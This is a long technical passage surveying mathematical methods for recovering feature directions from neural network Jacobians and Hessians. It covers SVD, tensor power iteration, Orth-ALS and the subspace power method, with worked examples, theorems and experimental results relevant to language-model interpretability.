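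A separate ambiguity affects steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding any vector w with Jw = 0 to a steering vector leaves its first-order effect unchanged. A vector that produces the right behaviour may therefore differ a lot from the direction that the network responds to. It is unclear how many such directions w real models have. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimate that, over ordinary text, effectively 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B influence its output. However, their 95 percent interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end far exceeds the layer's actual number of dimensions.

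### A cheaper version with a random projection

Computing the full Jacobian J between two layers of width d takes d backward passes, one for each output coordinate. Sarkar and Deka consider a similar number of passes, about 2,300 per input for Gemma-2-2B, intractable at scale. A faster method multiplies the output by a random matrix R with a few rows, say 32, and differentiates the result. This gives the smaller matrix RJ in 32 backward passes. The method uses the right singular vectors of RJ as input directions and multiplies each by J to get an output direction.

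Each row of RJ is a random mixture of the v_i in which strong features usually have more weight. If a few features are much stronger than the rest, 32 such mixtures capture most of the space those features span. But the method returns at most 32 directions, and the projection makes individual features harder to recover. Orthogonal output directions typically have inner products of around 1/√32, or 0.18, after projection to 32 dimensions, so even a network that meets all the conditions for the full SVD no longer meets them exactly. The projected version is still a useful starting point for slower methods. Researchers have used both the full and projected versions to fit linear deep causal transcoders, which did worse than quadratic and exponential ones at finding useful steering vectors.

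### Image generators

The method had some early success with networks that turn a random vector into an image. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, computed the leading right singular vectors of such a generator's Jacobian, took a small step along one of them, recomputed the Jacobian and repeated. In a generator of bedroom images, following the first singular vector changed the camera angle but kept the contents of the room. In a generator of faces, each path tended to change one or two attributes, such as hair length or the angle of the head.

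But the attribute that the first singular vector controlled depended on the starting point. From four starting points, moving along it changed head angle, gender, hair length and hair colour. The paths also curved. If the generator were a shallow network with fixed orthogonal directions, the set of singular vectors would be the same everywhere and only their order could change. So the singular vectors were useful local controls for the image, but they don't fit the sum-of-features model.

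Ramesh and colleagues then trained generators with a penalty that pushed the leading singular vectors towards the coordinate axes. Many coordinates came to control recognizable attributes, although in one generator three neighbouring coordinates all changed how dark the hair was. In *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) used a penalty to train generators so that changing different input coordinates changes the image in orthogonal directions. Both penalties make a new network fit the method better, but they can't help someone understand a network that is already trained.

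### Language models

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on language models. They first rescaled the activations at each layer so that they varied equally in every direction. Then they computed Jacobians between neighbouring layers on many inputs, stacked them into one tall matrix and took its right singular vectors. The rescaling changes which directions count as orthogonal, but the method still assumes that the features are orthogonal in the new coordinates. They compared the method with a baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which activations vary most and ignores how those directions affect later layers.

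In a small image classifier, the method found a single direction at each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the value along the method's direction to the average for the correct category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which is good evidence that they had understood what the direction did.

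On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian method improved only slightly on PCA. Its first four directions tracked the position of a word in the text, but PCA found those too, and most of the others had no clear meaning. With either set of directions, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions between layers before the model's cross-entropy loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. They could remove slightly more with the Jacobian directions, but the results were noisy. Using Jacobians to the final layer made little difference.

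Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because language models have more features than dimensions. That may be right, but the rotation ambiguity would be enough to explain the failure even if a model had fewer features than dimensions, as long as the features weren't orthogonal.

Steering results can make a Jacobian look more informative about features than it is. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using a modified Jacobian, computed on the phrase "The Golden Gate", to steer a model's continuations of other text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. This method multiplies by the whole matrix, so it would work equally well however the matrix was split into directions.

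### What the theory of the Jacobian lens proves

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if a layer's activations are Gaussian, the lens's average Jacobian is the slope of the best linear prediction of the output from those activations. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Even if activations were Gaussian, the theorem would describe only the matrix as a whole, which has the same rotation ambiguity as any other matrix.

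Ostrow and colleagues assume that the Jacobians in all contexts share one set of orthonormal input directions and one set of orthonormal output directions, plus a remainder that varies with context. If the remainders mostly cancel in the average and the gaps between singular values are large enough, Wedin's bound implies that the leading singular vectors of the lens are close to the shared directions. This result still relies on orthogonality and treats the context-specific effects as noise.

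The second result does not assume shared directions. In this result, the first right singular vector maximizes the product of three quantities: the average size of the response to a small step in that direction, the consistency of the response across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. Each subsequent vector maximizes the same product among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. This explains which directions the SVD favours, but a direction can have a large product without being a feature. In the two-feature example, a unit step along either true direction changes the linearized output by 1.17, while a unit step along their normalized sum changes it by 1.26, so the SVD returns the normalized sum first.

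Averaging can also erase the gaps between singular values that the SVD depends on. Ostrow and colleagues construct matrices that all have the same singular vectors and the same steeply falling singular values, but randomly reorder which value goes with which vector in each matrix. The average of these matrices has nearly equal singular values, so the SVD can no longer distinguish the directions.

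They tested the theory on two-layer transformers that track three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the singular vectors matched them in the predicted order in every training run. But the variables evolve independently, and each has its own block of the Jacobian in the ideal predictor for this task. Their directions are therefore orthogonal by construction, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when features overlap.

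The lens assigns each vocabulary token the direction Jᵀw, where w is the vector the model uses to score that token. Ostrow and colleagues show that this direction is a mixture of the right singular vectors. Token directions don't have to be orthogonal, so the lens might avoid the rotation ambiguity. If w equalled one output direction u_i and were orthogonal to all the others, Jᵀw would be exactly s_i v_i, however close v_i was to other input directions. The theory doesn't establish that any token's w meets this condition.

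## Using second derivatives: power iteration and orthogonalized least squares

A single Jacobian determines the feature directions only if they are orthogonal. The Hessian tensor has a third index, and under Kruskal's condition it is the sum of only one set of m rank-one terms. The tensor power method estimates these terms one at a time, while Orth-ALS estimates all m together.

Both are easiest to explain on a symmetric tensor:

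T = s_1 v_1 ⊗ v_1 ⊗ v_1 + … + s_m v_m ⊗ v_m ⊗ v_m

Here s_i is the strength of feature i. The third derivatives of a scalar network have this form, with s_i = σ_i‴(v_i · x). In a Hessian tensor, the output direction u_i replaces one of the three copies of v_i, and the algorithm keeps a separate estimate of u_i.

### The tensor power method

The method starts from a random unit vector z. At each step it multiplies every entry T_abc by z_b and z_c, sums over b and c, and rescales the resulting vector to length one. This requires no knowledge of the factors, but in terms of the factors the new vector is proportional to

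s_1 (v_1 · z)² v_1 + … + s_m (v_m · z)² v_m

For a Hessian tensor, automatic differentiation can compute the corresponding updates as second derivatives along the current estimates, without storing the tensor. The full tensor would have about 69 billion entries for a network with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Orthogonalized gradient iteration, a variant of Orth-ALS for language models, needs only gradients.

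The overlap of z with feature i is v_i · z. If the directions are orthogonal, the overlap after one step is proportional to s_i (v_i · z)². Multiplying by s_i gives (s_i v_i · z)², so the ratio of strength times overlap between two features squares at every step. For example, if one feature has strength 1 and overlap 0.5, and another has strength 2 and overlap 0.1, the products are 0.5 and 0.2, and their ratio is 2.5. Over three steps the ratio grows to 6.25, then 39, then 1,526. If there are no other features, z is then within 0.02 degrees of the first direction, even though the second feature is twice as strong. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) proves in general that, for orthogonal factors, z converges at a quadratic rate to the factor with the largest initial product.

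In power iteration on a matrix, each step multiplies the ratio of two features' overlaps with z by the ratio of their strengths, so z always converges to the strongest feature, and equally strong features never separate. On a tensor, z can converge to a weaker feature, depending on where it starts, and the method can separate equally strong features.

### Why random starts miss weak features

To find every feature, we can run the method from many random starting points, but finding a feature c times weaker than the rest takes about m^(c²) starts. The exponent is c² because the overlaps are normally distributed. The largest of m draws is around √(2 log m) standard deviations in magnitude, and the chance of a draw c times that large is roughly e^(−c² log m), or m^(−c²).

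The number of starts needed to reach a feature grows quickly as the feature gets weaker. If 30 orthogonal features are equally strong, it takes 30 starts on average to reach any given one. If one of them has half the strength of the other 29, it takes about 4,800 starts on average to reach it. At a quarter of the strength, it takes about 130 million.

Deflation is an alternative to restarts. After finding a factor, the algorithm subtracts it from the tensor and runs the power method on the remainder. This works when the factors are orthogonal and there is no noise, because the power method then finds each factor exactly, which it usually doesn't do when the factors aren't orthogonal.

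### What happens when directions overlap

Take two equally strong features with v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.2, 0.98). Their inner product is 0.2, so they are about 78 degrees apart.

Start the power method at the correct answer, z = v_1. The overlaps are 1 and 0.2, and their squares are 1 and 0.04. The next vector is therefore proportional to

v_1 + 0.04 v_2 = (1.008, 0.039)

This is already 2.2 degrees from v_1. The following steps bring the error to 3.1, 3.6 and 3.8 degrees. To find where it stops, let r be the overlap with v_2 divided by the overlap with v_1. One step changes r to

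(0.2 + r²) / (1 + 0.2r²)

The iteration converges to r = 2 − √3, or about 0.268, so the final vector is proportional to v_1 + 0.072 v_2 = (1.014, 0.070), which is 4.0 degrees from v_1. This error occurs without any noise, and more iterations don't reduce it.

*Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) gives the general explanation. The power method stays at a true direction when the factors are orthogonal, because the other factors contribute nothing there. If the factors are only incoherent, the others still contribute a little, and the method settles at a nearby point. For small inner products, the error is roughly the square of the inner product. Reducing the inner product from 0.2 to 0.02 in the example reduces the error from 4.0 to 0.024 degrees.

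These errors also affect deflation. Subtracting the estimated factor from the example's tensor leaves an error about 12 percent as large as the factor. Over many subtractions, such errors can add up and hide weak features.

Power iteration fails completely when the inner products are larger. For two equally strong features, the update has separate stable points near v_1 and v_2 only if their inner product is less than 1/3. In the earlier example with v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.6, and almost every starting point converges to (0.89, 0.45). This direction is halfway between the two features, and it is the same one that the SVD of the Jacobian returned. Using a Hessian tensor with perpendicular output directions raises the limit from 1/3 to 1/2, which is still below 0.6. Power iteration can't find the Hessian tensor's decomposition in this example, even though Kruskal's condition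 guarantees that the decomposition is unique.

### Alternating least squares

Alternating least squares (ALS) estimates all m factors together. According to *Convergence of the alternating least squares algorithm for CP tensor decompositions* (Hu, Iwen and colleagues, 2025), Carroll and Chang proposed it in 1970, as did Harshman separately, and it is still the standard method in practice.

Alternating least squares (ALS) estimates three vectors, a_i, b_i and c_i, for each of the m factors. It tries to minimize the sum of squared differences between T and the sum of the estimated factors a_i ⊗ b_i ⊗ c_i. Optimizing over all three sets at once is hard, but if the b_i and c_i stay fixed, finding the best a_i is an ordinary linear least-squares problem with an exact solution. ALS solves for the a_i, then the b_i, then the c_i, and repeats, and no step can increase the squared error.

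For each solution, ALS first computes a power step for every estimate by multiplying T by b_i and c_i. It then multiplies the results by the inverse of a matrix H with entries (b_i · b_j)(c_i · c_j), which corrects for overlap between the estimates. Because of this correction, ALS stays at the true factors once it reaches them, even if they aren't orthogonal. The power method lacks this correction, so it drifts 4 degrees away in the example.

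ALS often fails to reach the true factors from a random start, especially when their strengths are uneven. In high dimensions, random estimates are nearly orthogonal, so H is close to the identity and the correction has almost no effect. The first steps are then close to m separate runs of the power method, most of which move toward the strongest factors. Sharan and Valiant (2017) set out to fix this problem in *Orthogonalized ALS*, the published version of their paper, where they describe it as several estimates "chasing after" the same factor. If three estimates gather around one strong factor, its strength can be split among them in almost any proportion, and two other factors have no estimate near them. ALS may then stop at a poor local optimum, where no small change to the estimates reduces the error.

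### Orth-ALS, step by step

Orth-ALS makes one change to ALS: before each update, it makes the estimates orthogonal.

1. Draw m random unit vectors for each of the three sets of estimates.
2. Orthogonalize each set in order. Leave the first vector alone, subtract from the second its projection onto the first, subtract from the third its projections onto the first two, and so on. Rescale every vector to length one.
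3. Apply the ALS update to the orthogonalized vectors. H is now exactly the identity, so this is one power step for each estimate.
4. Rescale the results to length one and store them as the new estimates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then calculate the strength of each factor by multiplying T by its three estimated vectors.

Step 2 never changes the first estimate, so that estimate follows the ordinary power method. Once the first estimate has converged to a factor, the second starts every update perpendicular to the first and so has almost no overlap with that factor. The second estimate therefore has to converge to a different factor, even if the first factor is much stronger.

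Unlike the SVD, this procedure can return directions that are not orthogonal. It returns the vectors after the update in step 3, which moves them away from their orthogonal positions.

In the example with an inner product of 0.2, the first estimate settles at (0.998, 0.069), 4.0 degrees from v_1. Step 2 turns the second estimate into the perpendicular vector (−0.069, 0.998), which is 15.5 degrees from v_2. Its overlap with v_1 is −0.069, and its overlap with v_2 is 0.964. The update squares these overlaps, which gives

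0.0048 v_1 + 0.929 v_2 = (0.190, 0.910)

This vector is 0.3 degrees from v_2. The final estimates are 74 degrees apart, compared with 78 for the true directions. The second estimate is more accurate than the first because squaring shrinks a small overlap much more than a large one.

Orthogonalization doesn't fix the earlier example with an inner product of 0.6. The first estimate converges to the direction halfway between the features. The perpendicular vector has overlaps of −0.447 and 0.447 with them, and both squares are 0.2. The update therefore adds v_1 and v_2 in equal amounts, so Orth-ALS returns the same wrong halfway direction for both estimates.

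Plain ALS can do better here if it starts close enough to the true factors. When ALS updates all three sets in parallel, each step near the true factors multiplies the error by about 2c/(1 + c²), where c is the inner product of the two features. This multiplier is less than 1 whenever the directions differ, so ALS converges to the exact answer. Convergence is slow for c = 0.6, where the multiplier is 0.88, and faster for c = 0.2, where it is 0.38. Starting plain ALS from the Orth-ALS estimates in that example reduces the larger of the two errors from 4.0 degrees to 1.8, 0.6 and 0.25 degrees in three steps.

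On the code page for *Orthogonalized ALS*, the developers recommend trying Hybrid-ALS first and tuning the number of orthogonalized iterations. Hybrid-ALS orthogonalizes for a few iterations and then continues as plain ALS. They found it useful when factors are highly correlated, as often happens in low dimensions. The example with an inner product of 0.6 suggests a reason to use few orthogonalized iterations, since too many would bring both estimates to the same point before plain ALS begins.

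### What Sharan and Valiant proved

Their main theorem concerns an exact symmetric tensor with m factors in d dimensions. Let ρ be the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. The earlier condition that ρ c_max be much smaller than 1/m² means more precisely that ρ c_max m² goes to zero as m grows. The algorithm starts from random unit vectors. After every O(log m + log log d) steps, it counts one more estimate as finished and replaces the unfinished ones with new random vectors.

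With high probability, the estimates then converge to the true factors, up to order, within a number of steps proportional to m(log m + log log d). The estimate w_i of each direction satisfies

‖w_i − v_i‖² ≤ C ρ m · max(c_max², 1/d²)

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The relative error in each strength is at most a constant times the larger of c_max and 1/d. For random directions, the condition amounts to the d^(1/4) limit on m.

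The bound has to allow some error to remain however long the algorithm runs, as the 4-degree error in the example shows. But the bound is proportional to c_max, while the actual error for two equally strong features is roughly proportional to c_max², so the bound is quite loose when the directions are nearly orthogonal. The theorem also doesn't cover noise. Part of a language model is only approximately a shallow network, so its tensor would not satisfy the assumptions exactly even if its features were incoherent enough.

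The proof proceeds by induction over the factors. The first estimate follows the power method, so the proof begins by showing that the power method works. Call the feature with the largest product of strength and overlap the leader, and let β be the largest product among the other features divided by the leader's. With orthogonal directions, β squares at every step. If it starts at 0.97, for example, it is 0.61 after four steps and 0.02 after seven. With other directions, its next value is at most

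ρ c_max + β² + 3ρ m c_max β²

The first term comes from the leader's own overlap with the other features, and the last from interference among all the features. Early on, interference could eliminate the leader's advantage. Sharan and Valiant show that β starts at no more than 1 − 5/m^(1+ε) with high probability, where ε is a small positive number. The leader's advantage may therefore be only slightly larger than 1/m^(1+ε), and the interference, which is around ρ m c_max, must be smaller than that. Dividing by m, ρ c_max must be below 1/m^(2+ε), which explains the square in the theorem's condition. Later, β² becomes negligible and the term ρ c_max limits how small β can get.

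The induction step assumes that the algorithm has already found some of the factors. Because the true directions are incoherent, the estimates of these factors remain close to them after orthogonalization. Subtracting the next estimate's projections onto the orthogonalized estimates almost eliminates its overlap with the factors already found, and changes its relative overlap with the others by at most a factor of about 1 + 1/m^(1+ε). The updates to the next estimate then behave like the power method run on the remaining factors.

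This argument requires the next estimate to start at random, so that one of the remaining factors has a clear lead. But by the time the earlier estimates have converged, the later ones have been updated many times and are no longer random, so the version in the theorem keeps replacing unfinished estimates with new random ones. The version people run leaves out these replacements, which Sharan and Valiant considered unnecessary because all the factors in their experiments seemed to converge within the first round of about log m steps. The recovery guarantee therefore applies to a slower algorithm than the one they tested.

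### A better theorem for random directions

For random directions, Sharan and Valiant's result for the power method requires only that m be much smaller than d. If the ratio of strengths is also at most a power of log d, one random start converges to some true factor in about log log d steps with high probability, with an error of around 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Guaranteed Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition via Alternating Rank-1 Updates* (2014) had needed about log d steps, and it guaranteed convergence from scratch only with a starting vector from the SVD of slices of the tensor.

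The improvement from d^(1/4) to d comes from a different proof. The argument with β must bound the interference by its worst case, because the overlaps stop being independent after one step. For random directions, Sharan and Valiant instead write the result of all the steps directly in terms of the initial overlaps and the inner products between features. This lets them use the randomness to show that most of the interference cancels.

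The theorem guarantees only one factor per start. It doesn't remove the need for a huge number of restarts to find weak features, and it doesn't extend to the later estimates in Orth-ALS. But it supports their view that the d^(1/4) limit for Orth-ALS comes from their analysis, not the algorithm, because the same worst-case argument gives d^(1/4) for the power method, where they know it is far too pessimistic. Convergence is not rapid in every setting, however, since Wu and Zhou (2022) prove in *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration* that for four-way tensors with between d^(3/2) and d² random factors, the number of steps must grow at least as a power of d.

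### How well Orth-ALS works in experiments

In the main experiment, Sharan and Valiant generated tensors with 30 random factors in 100 dimensions. The factors' strengths were either equal or spaced geometrically, with the strongest up to 100 times the weakest. They counted a factor as recovered if some estimate had a correlation of at least 0.9 with it in all three sets of vectors. They repeated each test on 10 new tensors.

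Without noise, Orth-ALS and Hybrid-ALS recovered all 30 factors even when the strengths were very uneven. Plain ALS and the power method did poorly with uneven strengths, and starting them from an SVD didn't fix this. The power method had only 100 starts for each tensor, which would miss one factor on average even if each start were equally likely to reach any of the 30. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 5 percent of each entry, Orth-ALS and Hybrid-ALS missed only the weakest factors in the most uneven tensors.

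They also tried simultaneous diagonalization, an older method that multiplies the tensor by two random vectors to get two matrices and recovers the factors from their eigenvectors. Without noise, it is guaranteed to work if the factors are linearly independent, a much weaker condition than the Orth-ALS theorem requires. But it is extremely sensitive to small errors in the tensor.

These results go far beyond the theorem. Thirty random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a c_max of about 0.3, while 1/m² is about 0.001. But a correlation of 0.9 allows an error of up to 26 degrees, so the experiment mainly shows that Orth-ALS finds a direction near each factor. Judging how accurate those directions are would require measuring the angles.

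Orthogonalization can't be applied directly to more than d estimates. For tensors with more than 50 factors in 50 dimensions, Sharan and Valiant therefore decomposed the tensor in stages, subtracting the factors they had already found (deflation). Each factor was 1.05 times as strong as the next. Orth-ALS recovered significantly more factors than plain ALS, although no theorem covers this staged procedure.

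The last test used real data. The researchers counted how often each triple of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia occurred close together, within a window of three or five words. They replaced each count n with log(1 + n) and decomposed the resulting tensor into 100 factors. Each word's entries in the factors formed a vector. They then compared similarities between these vectors with human judgments, and used the vectors to complete analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". As a baseline, they applied an SVD to a matrix of counts for pairs of words. With a window of five words, the results were:

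| Method | Similarity, WordSim | Similarity, MEN | Mixed analogies | Syntactic analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ALS | 0.44 | 0.51 | 37% | 37% |
| Orth-ALS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 46% | 47% |
| Matrix SVD | 0.59 | 0.68 | 54% | 62% |

Orth-ALS did better than plain ALS on every task and took about 80 minutes instead of 100, but the plain matrix method beat both throughout. Sharan and Valiant were unsure why. They suggested that the tensor might be too sparse, that the logarithm might be the wrong scaling for triples, or that nearby words might have little structure beyond what pairs already capture. The test can't measure recovery, because nobody knows the true factors of Wikipedia's word counts, or whether there are any. None of the experiments used derivatives of a neural network.

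### Has anyone loosened the condition?

Several later papers improve on parts of the theorem. Huang, Li and You (2018), in *Guaranteed Simultaneous Asymmetric Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares*, consider the original bound on the number of steps loose because the proof treats the factors one after another. They prove that a version of orthogonalized ALS converges to the r strongest factors simultaneously, in about log log(1/ε) steps for an error of ε. Unlike Orth-ALS, their algorithm doesn't require the total number of factors as an input. It also allows the three vectors of a factor to differ, which a Hessian tensor requires. However, their theorem assumes exactly orthogonal factors with distinct strengths, so it doesn't cover features that overlap, and it tolerates less noise when the strengths are closer together.

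Two other results also require inner products of order 1/m² or less. One is for a spectral method for choosing starting points, introduced in *High-Dimensional Tensor Classification with CP Low-Rank Discriminant Structure* (2024). The other is Hu and colleagues' theorem for plain ALS, which requires both c_max and the initial error to be below a constant times 1/(ρm²). The constant in their proof is about 0.00017, so two equally strong features must have an inner product below about 0.00004, although ALS converges in the example with an inner product of 0.2.

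One advantage of their theorem over the guarantee for Orth-ALS is that the error goes to zero. Together, the two theorems would guarantee exact recovery by Hybrid-ALS if Orth-ALS got close enough for the ALS theorem to apply. With equal strengths, the Orth-ALS error bound guarantees this only if c_max is well below m^(−5/2) and d is well above m^(5/2), which is stricter than what either theorem requires alone.

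Arvanitakis, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2025), in *Guarantees for Alternating Least Squares in Overparameterized Tensor Decomposition*, avoid assuming incoherence by having ALS fit a number of factors proportional to m², where m is the number in the true tensor. From a random start, ALS then reproduces the tensor to any desired accuracy in a constant number of steps, with high probability. The true factors can be strongly correlated, as long as their condition numbers are at most some power of m and the number of fitted factors is at most a small power of d. This guarantees prediction but not recovery, because many decompositions reproduce the same tensor when there are so many spare factors, and the fitted directions don't have to match the true ones.

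In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that develops theorems in machine learning theory. They asked it whether an iterative method can succeed with far fewer than m² fitted factors, an open question from Arvanitakis and colleagues' line of work. The system produced a theorem for an algorithm that runs power updates from about m^(5/3) random starts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm discards starts that haven't converged and groups the rest into clusters. If there are exactly m clusters, it passes one representative of each to ALS, so it ends with one estimate for each true factor, unlike the overparameterized version of ALS.

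The theorem applies to tensors whose factors have received a small random perturbation. Before the perturbation, each direction's absolute inner products with all the others must add up to at most 1/16,384. This allows a c_max of order 1/m, which improves on 1/m² when m is large. The strengths must also start within 0.125 percent of one another. Zhang and colleagues describe the theorem as partial progress because the original question has no such restrictions. The bound of 1/16,384 is also a problem, because about 99.7 percent of pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions would exceed it.

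## When there are more features than dimensions

Orth-ALS makes its estimates orthogonal before each update, but at most d vectors in d dimensions can be mutually orthogonal. With d + 1 estimates, the last one becomes zero when the algorithm subtracts its projections onto the others, which leaves nothing to update. Simultaneous diagonalization can also recover at most d features, because it requires linearly independent directions.

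The matrices v_i v_iᵀ can be linearly independent even when the v_i are not, for up to roughly d²/2 features. In their 2025 paper on networks with biases, Fornasier and colleagues use this to recover directions from Hessians. Their algorithm first finds the space that the v_i v_iᵀ span and then searches it for matrices of rank one.

### Finding the space

Call the space W. Every Hessian of a scalar network is a combination of the v_i v_iᵀ, so every Hessian lies in W. One Hessian is a single point in an m-dimensional space, but Hessians at enough different inputs will normally span it. The procedure is:

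1. Draw N random inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Estimate the Hessian at each input by finite differences.
3. Write each Hessian as a column of d² numbers, and put the columns side by side in a matrix.
4. Compute the SVD of this matrix and keep the first m left singular vectors. They span the estimate of W.

The SVD failed to find individual directions in a Jacobian because it always returns orthogonal vectors. That isn't a problem here because the algorithm only needs the space, so any basis for it works.

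However, the Hessians have to vary across inputs, which they don't if every response is a square. To rule this out, Fornasier and colleagues write each Hessian as a column vector h, average h hᵀ over Gaussian inputs, and assume that the m-th largest eigenvalue of the average is at least some α > 0. They also sketch why random directions should satisfy this assumption.

A network with several outputs has one Hessian per output at each input, and all of them lie in W. The extra Hessians help when the activation is quadratic, but each output's Hessian is then the same at every input, so together they span at most as many dimensions as there are outputs. If there are more features than outputs, they can't span all of W.

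### Searching the space for features

For a unit vector u, let the score F(u) be the squared length of the projection of u uᵀ onto W. The matrix u uᵀ has length one, so the score is between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when u uᵀ lies in W. The true directions therefore all score 1, and typically no others do if m is not too close to d²/2.

The subspace power method looks for these maxima by gradient ascent on the unit sphere. It starts from a random unit vector and repeats the update

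u ← (u + 2γ P(u uᵀ) u) / ‖u + 2γ P(u uᵀ) u‖

where γ is the step size and P is the projection onto the estimate of W.

Here is an example with four features in three dimensions. Let the directions be the diagonals of a cube, which are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), each divided by √3. Any two have an inner product of 1/3 or −1/3. Every v_i v_iᵀ has 1/3 in all three diagonal entries, and W turns out to be the set of all symmetric matrices whose three diagonal entries are equal. For u = (a, b, c), the score is

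F(u) = 4/3 − (a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)

This equals 1 only when a², b² and c² are all 1/3, so u is one of the four diagonals or its negative. The score has no other local maxima, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong answer. If the search starts at (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is 15.8 degrees from the nearest diagonal, the first three steps with γ = 2 reduce the error to 10.7, 6.4 and 3.5 degrees, and further steps bring it to zero.

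The method also works for the earlier pair v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), as long as the responses aren't squares. Power iteration and Orth-ALS both converged to the direction halfway between v_1 and v_2. That direction scores 16/17, or about 0.94, but it is the lowest point between two maxima, so the search moves away from it and towards a true direction.

When an ascent converges, the algorithm accepts the result only if its score is above a threshold β (the proof uses β = 1/2). Otherwise it draws a new starting point. The algorithm continues until it has m different directions.

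The threshold is needed because errors in W can create false maxima. Suppose there is a single feature v, and let b be a unit vector perpendicular to it. If noise replaces v vᵀ with √(1 − δ²) v vᵀ − δ b bᵀ, the search can stop at b, where the score is δ². With δ = 0.1, the false maximum scores 0.01 and the true direction scores 0.99, so the two are easy to tell apart. Kileel and colleagues prove that noise can always create false maxima like this, even with only one feature.

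### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The theorem covers networks of the form

f(x) = g(v_1 · x + τ_1) + … + g(v_m · x + τ_m)

in which all units share a known response function g and the τ_i are biases. Besides the assumption about the Hessians, it requires the following:

- The v_i are independent random draws from the unit sphere. With high probability they then satisfy the restricted isometry property and the other two incoherence conditions.
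- The first three derivatives of g are continuous and bounded. This excludes the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.
- All biases lie in an interval around zero on which g′ keeps the same sign and g″ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. For the response function tanh the biases can be up to about 0.6 in size, and for the sigmoid up to about 1.5. The average slope of g under Gaussian inputs must also have the same sign for every allowed bias.
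- g′ is not a polynomial of degree three or less, and g² has a finite average under Gaussian inputs.
- The algorithm knows m and can query the network without noise.

If d is large enough and m log² m is at most a constant times d², the algorithm recovers every direction with high probability. The error in the directions is at most a constant times (m/α)^(1/4) √ε, where ε is the accuracy of the numerical derivatives. Because of the square root, reducing this bound tenfold requires derivatives that are a hundred times more accurate.

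The whole procedure takes on the order of d m² log² m queries, most of them for the Hessians. The theorem requires somewhat more than m + m² log m / d Hessians, and each takes about d² queries.

The Hessians determine each direction only up to sign, because v vᵀ stays the same when v changes sign. Fornasier and colleagues therefore compute the second and third derivatives of f at x = 0 along each recovered direction. Every feature contributes to these derivatives, but the inner products between the recovered directions are known, so solving a linear system separates the contributions. This gives g″(τ_i) for each unit, which corresponds to only one bias because g″ is strictly monotonic. The third derivative changes sign with v_i, so it determines the correct sign. Gradient descent then refines the biases.

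For a language model, memory would be an obstacle even if derivatives took no computation. With d = 4,096 and twice as many features as dimensions, a basis for W consists of 8,192 matrices with almost 17 million entries each. Storing it takes about 550 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and a straightforward implementation reads all of it at every step of every ascent.

### Where the proof stops

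The theorem guarantees that the directions the algorithm accepts are correct, but it doesn't bound the number of random starts needed to find them. Fornasier and colleagues prove a polynomial running time only when m is proportional to d. When m grows faster than d, ascents may end at false maxima, and nobody has proved that this happens rarely enough to keep the running time polynomial.

The proof relies on Kileel and colleagues' analysis of the score's maxima. For random directions with m well below d², they show that every local maximum with a score above a certain level is close to a true direction. If W is exact, this level is a constant times m log² m / d². The theorem doesn't cover maxima below this level. In simulations, a random starting point scores around m/d², up to a constant, so it usually falls short of the level by a factor of log² m, which is about 81 for 8,192 features.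 The ascent never lowers the score, but it could stop at a false maximum before it reaches the level. Kileel and colleagues leave open whether false maxima exist when there is no noise.

Fornasier and colleagues also have a stronger theorem, which rules out false maxima when W is exact. For Hessians, it requires the sum of (v_i · x)² over all features to be at most 1 + 1/60 for every unit vector x. The average of this sum over all x is m/d, so m can be at most 1.7 percent larger than d, however the directions are arranged. For random directions, the proof needs m to be at most a small fraction of d. The cube fails the condition because its sum is 4/3 for every x, even though its score has no false maxima. They also cite an earlier analysis of the method that was limited to m < 2d. "Proportional to d" therefore covers very little superposition, at least where the constants are known.

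Even without false maxima, the algorithm has to find each of the m true directions at least once. If each start is equally likely to reach any of them, this takes about m log m starts, but that assumption is also unproven.

### Experiments and the ceiling

In practice the method works far beyond the range where it has a polynomial-time guarantee. Fornasier and colleagues tested it on networks with tanh responses, random directions and biases between −0.5 and 0.5. For the largest network, which had 50 inputs and 1,000 units, they used about 3,900 Hessians and about 34,500 random starts with 1,000 steps each. The algorithm recovered the directions, signs and biases in all 10 repetitions at every size they tried. Finding the directions took at most 112 seconds on one graphics processor, and the whole procedure took less than five minutes. Accuracy was worse for small d when m was close to its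 limit.

As a baseline, they trained a second network of the same shape to imitate the first. This worked with few units, but with 50 inputs and 1,000 units it failed even after they tried several learning rates and trained for 50 minutes.

The only noise in these experiments was the error in the numerical derivatives. Kileel and colleagues tested the effect of noise separately, on four-way tensors with 200 random factors in 40 dimensions. They found one factor at a time and subtracted it before looking for the next. The errors were proportional to the noise and, to their surprise, did not build up over the 200 subtractions.

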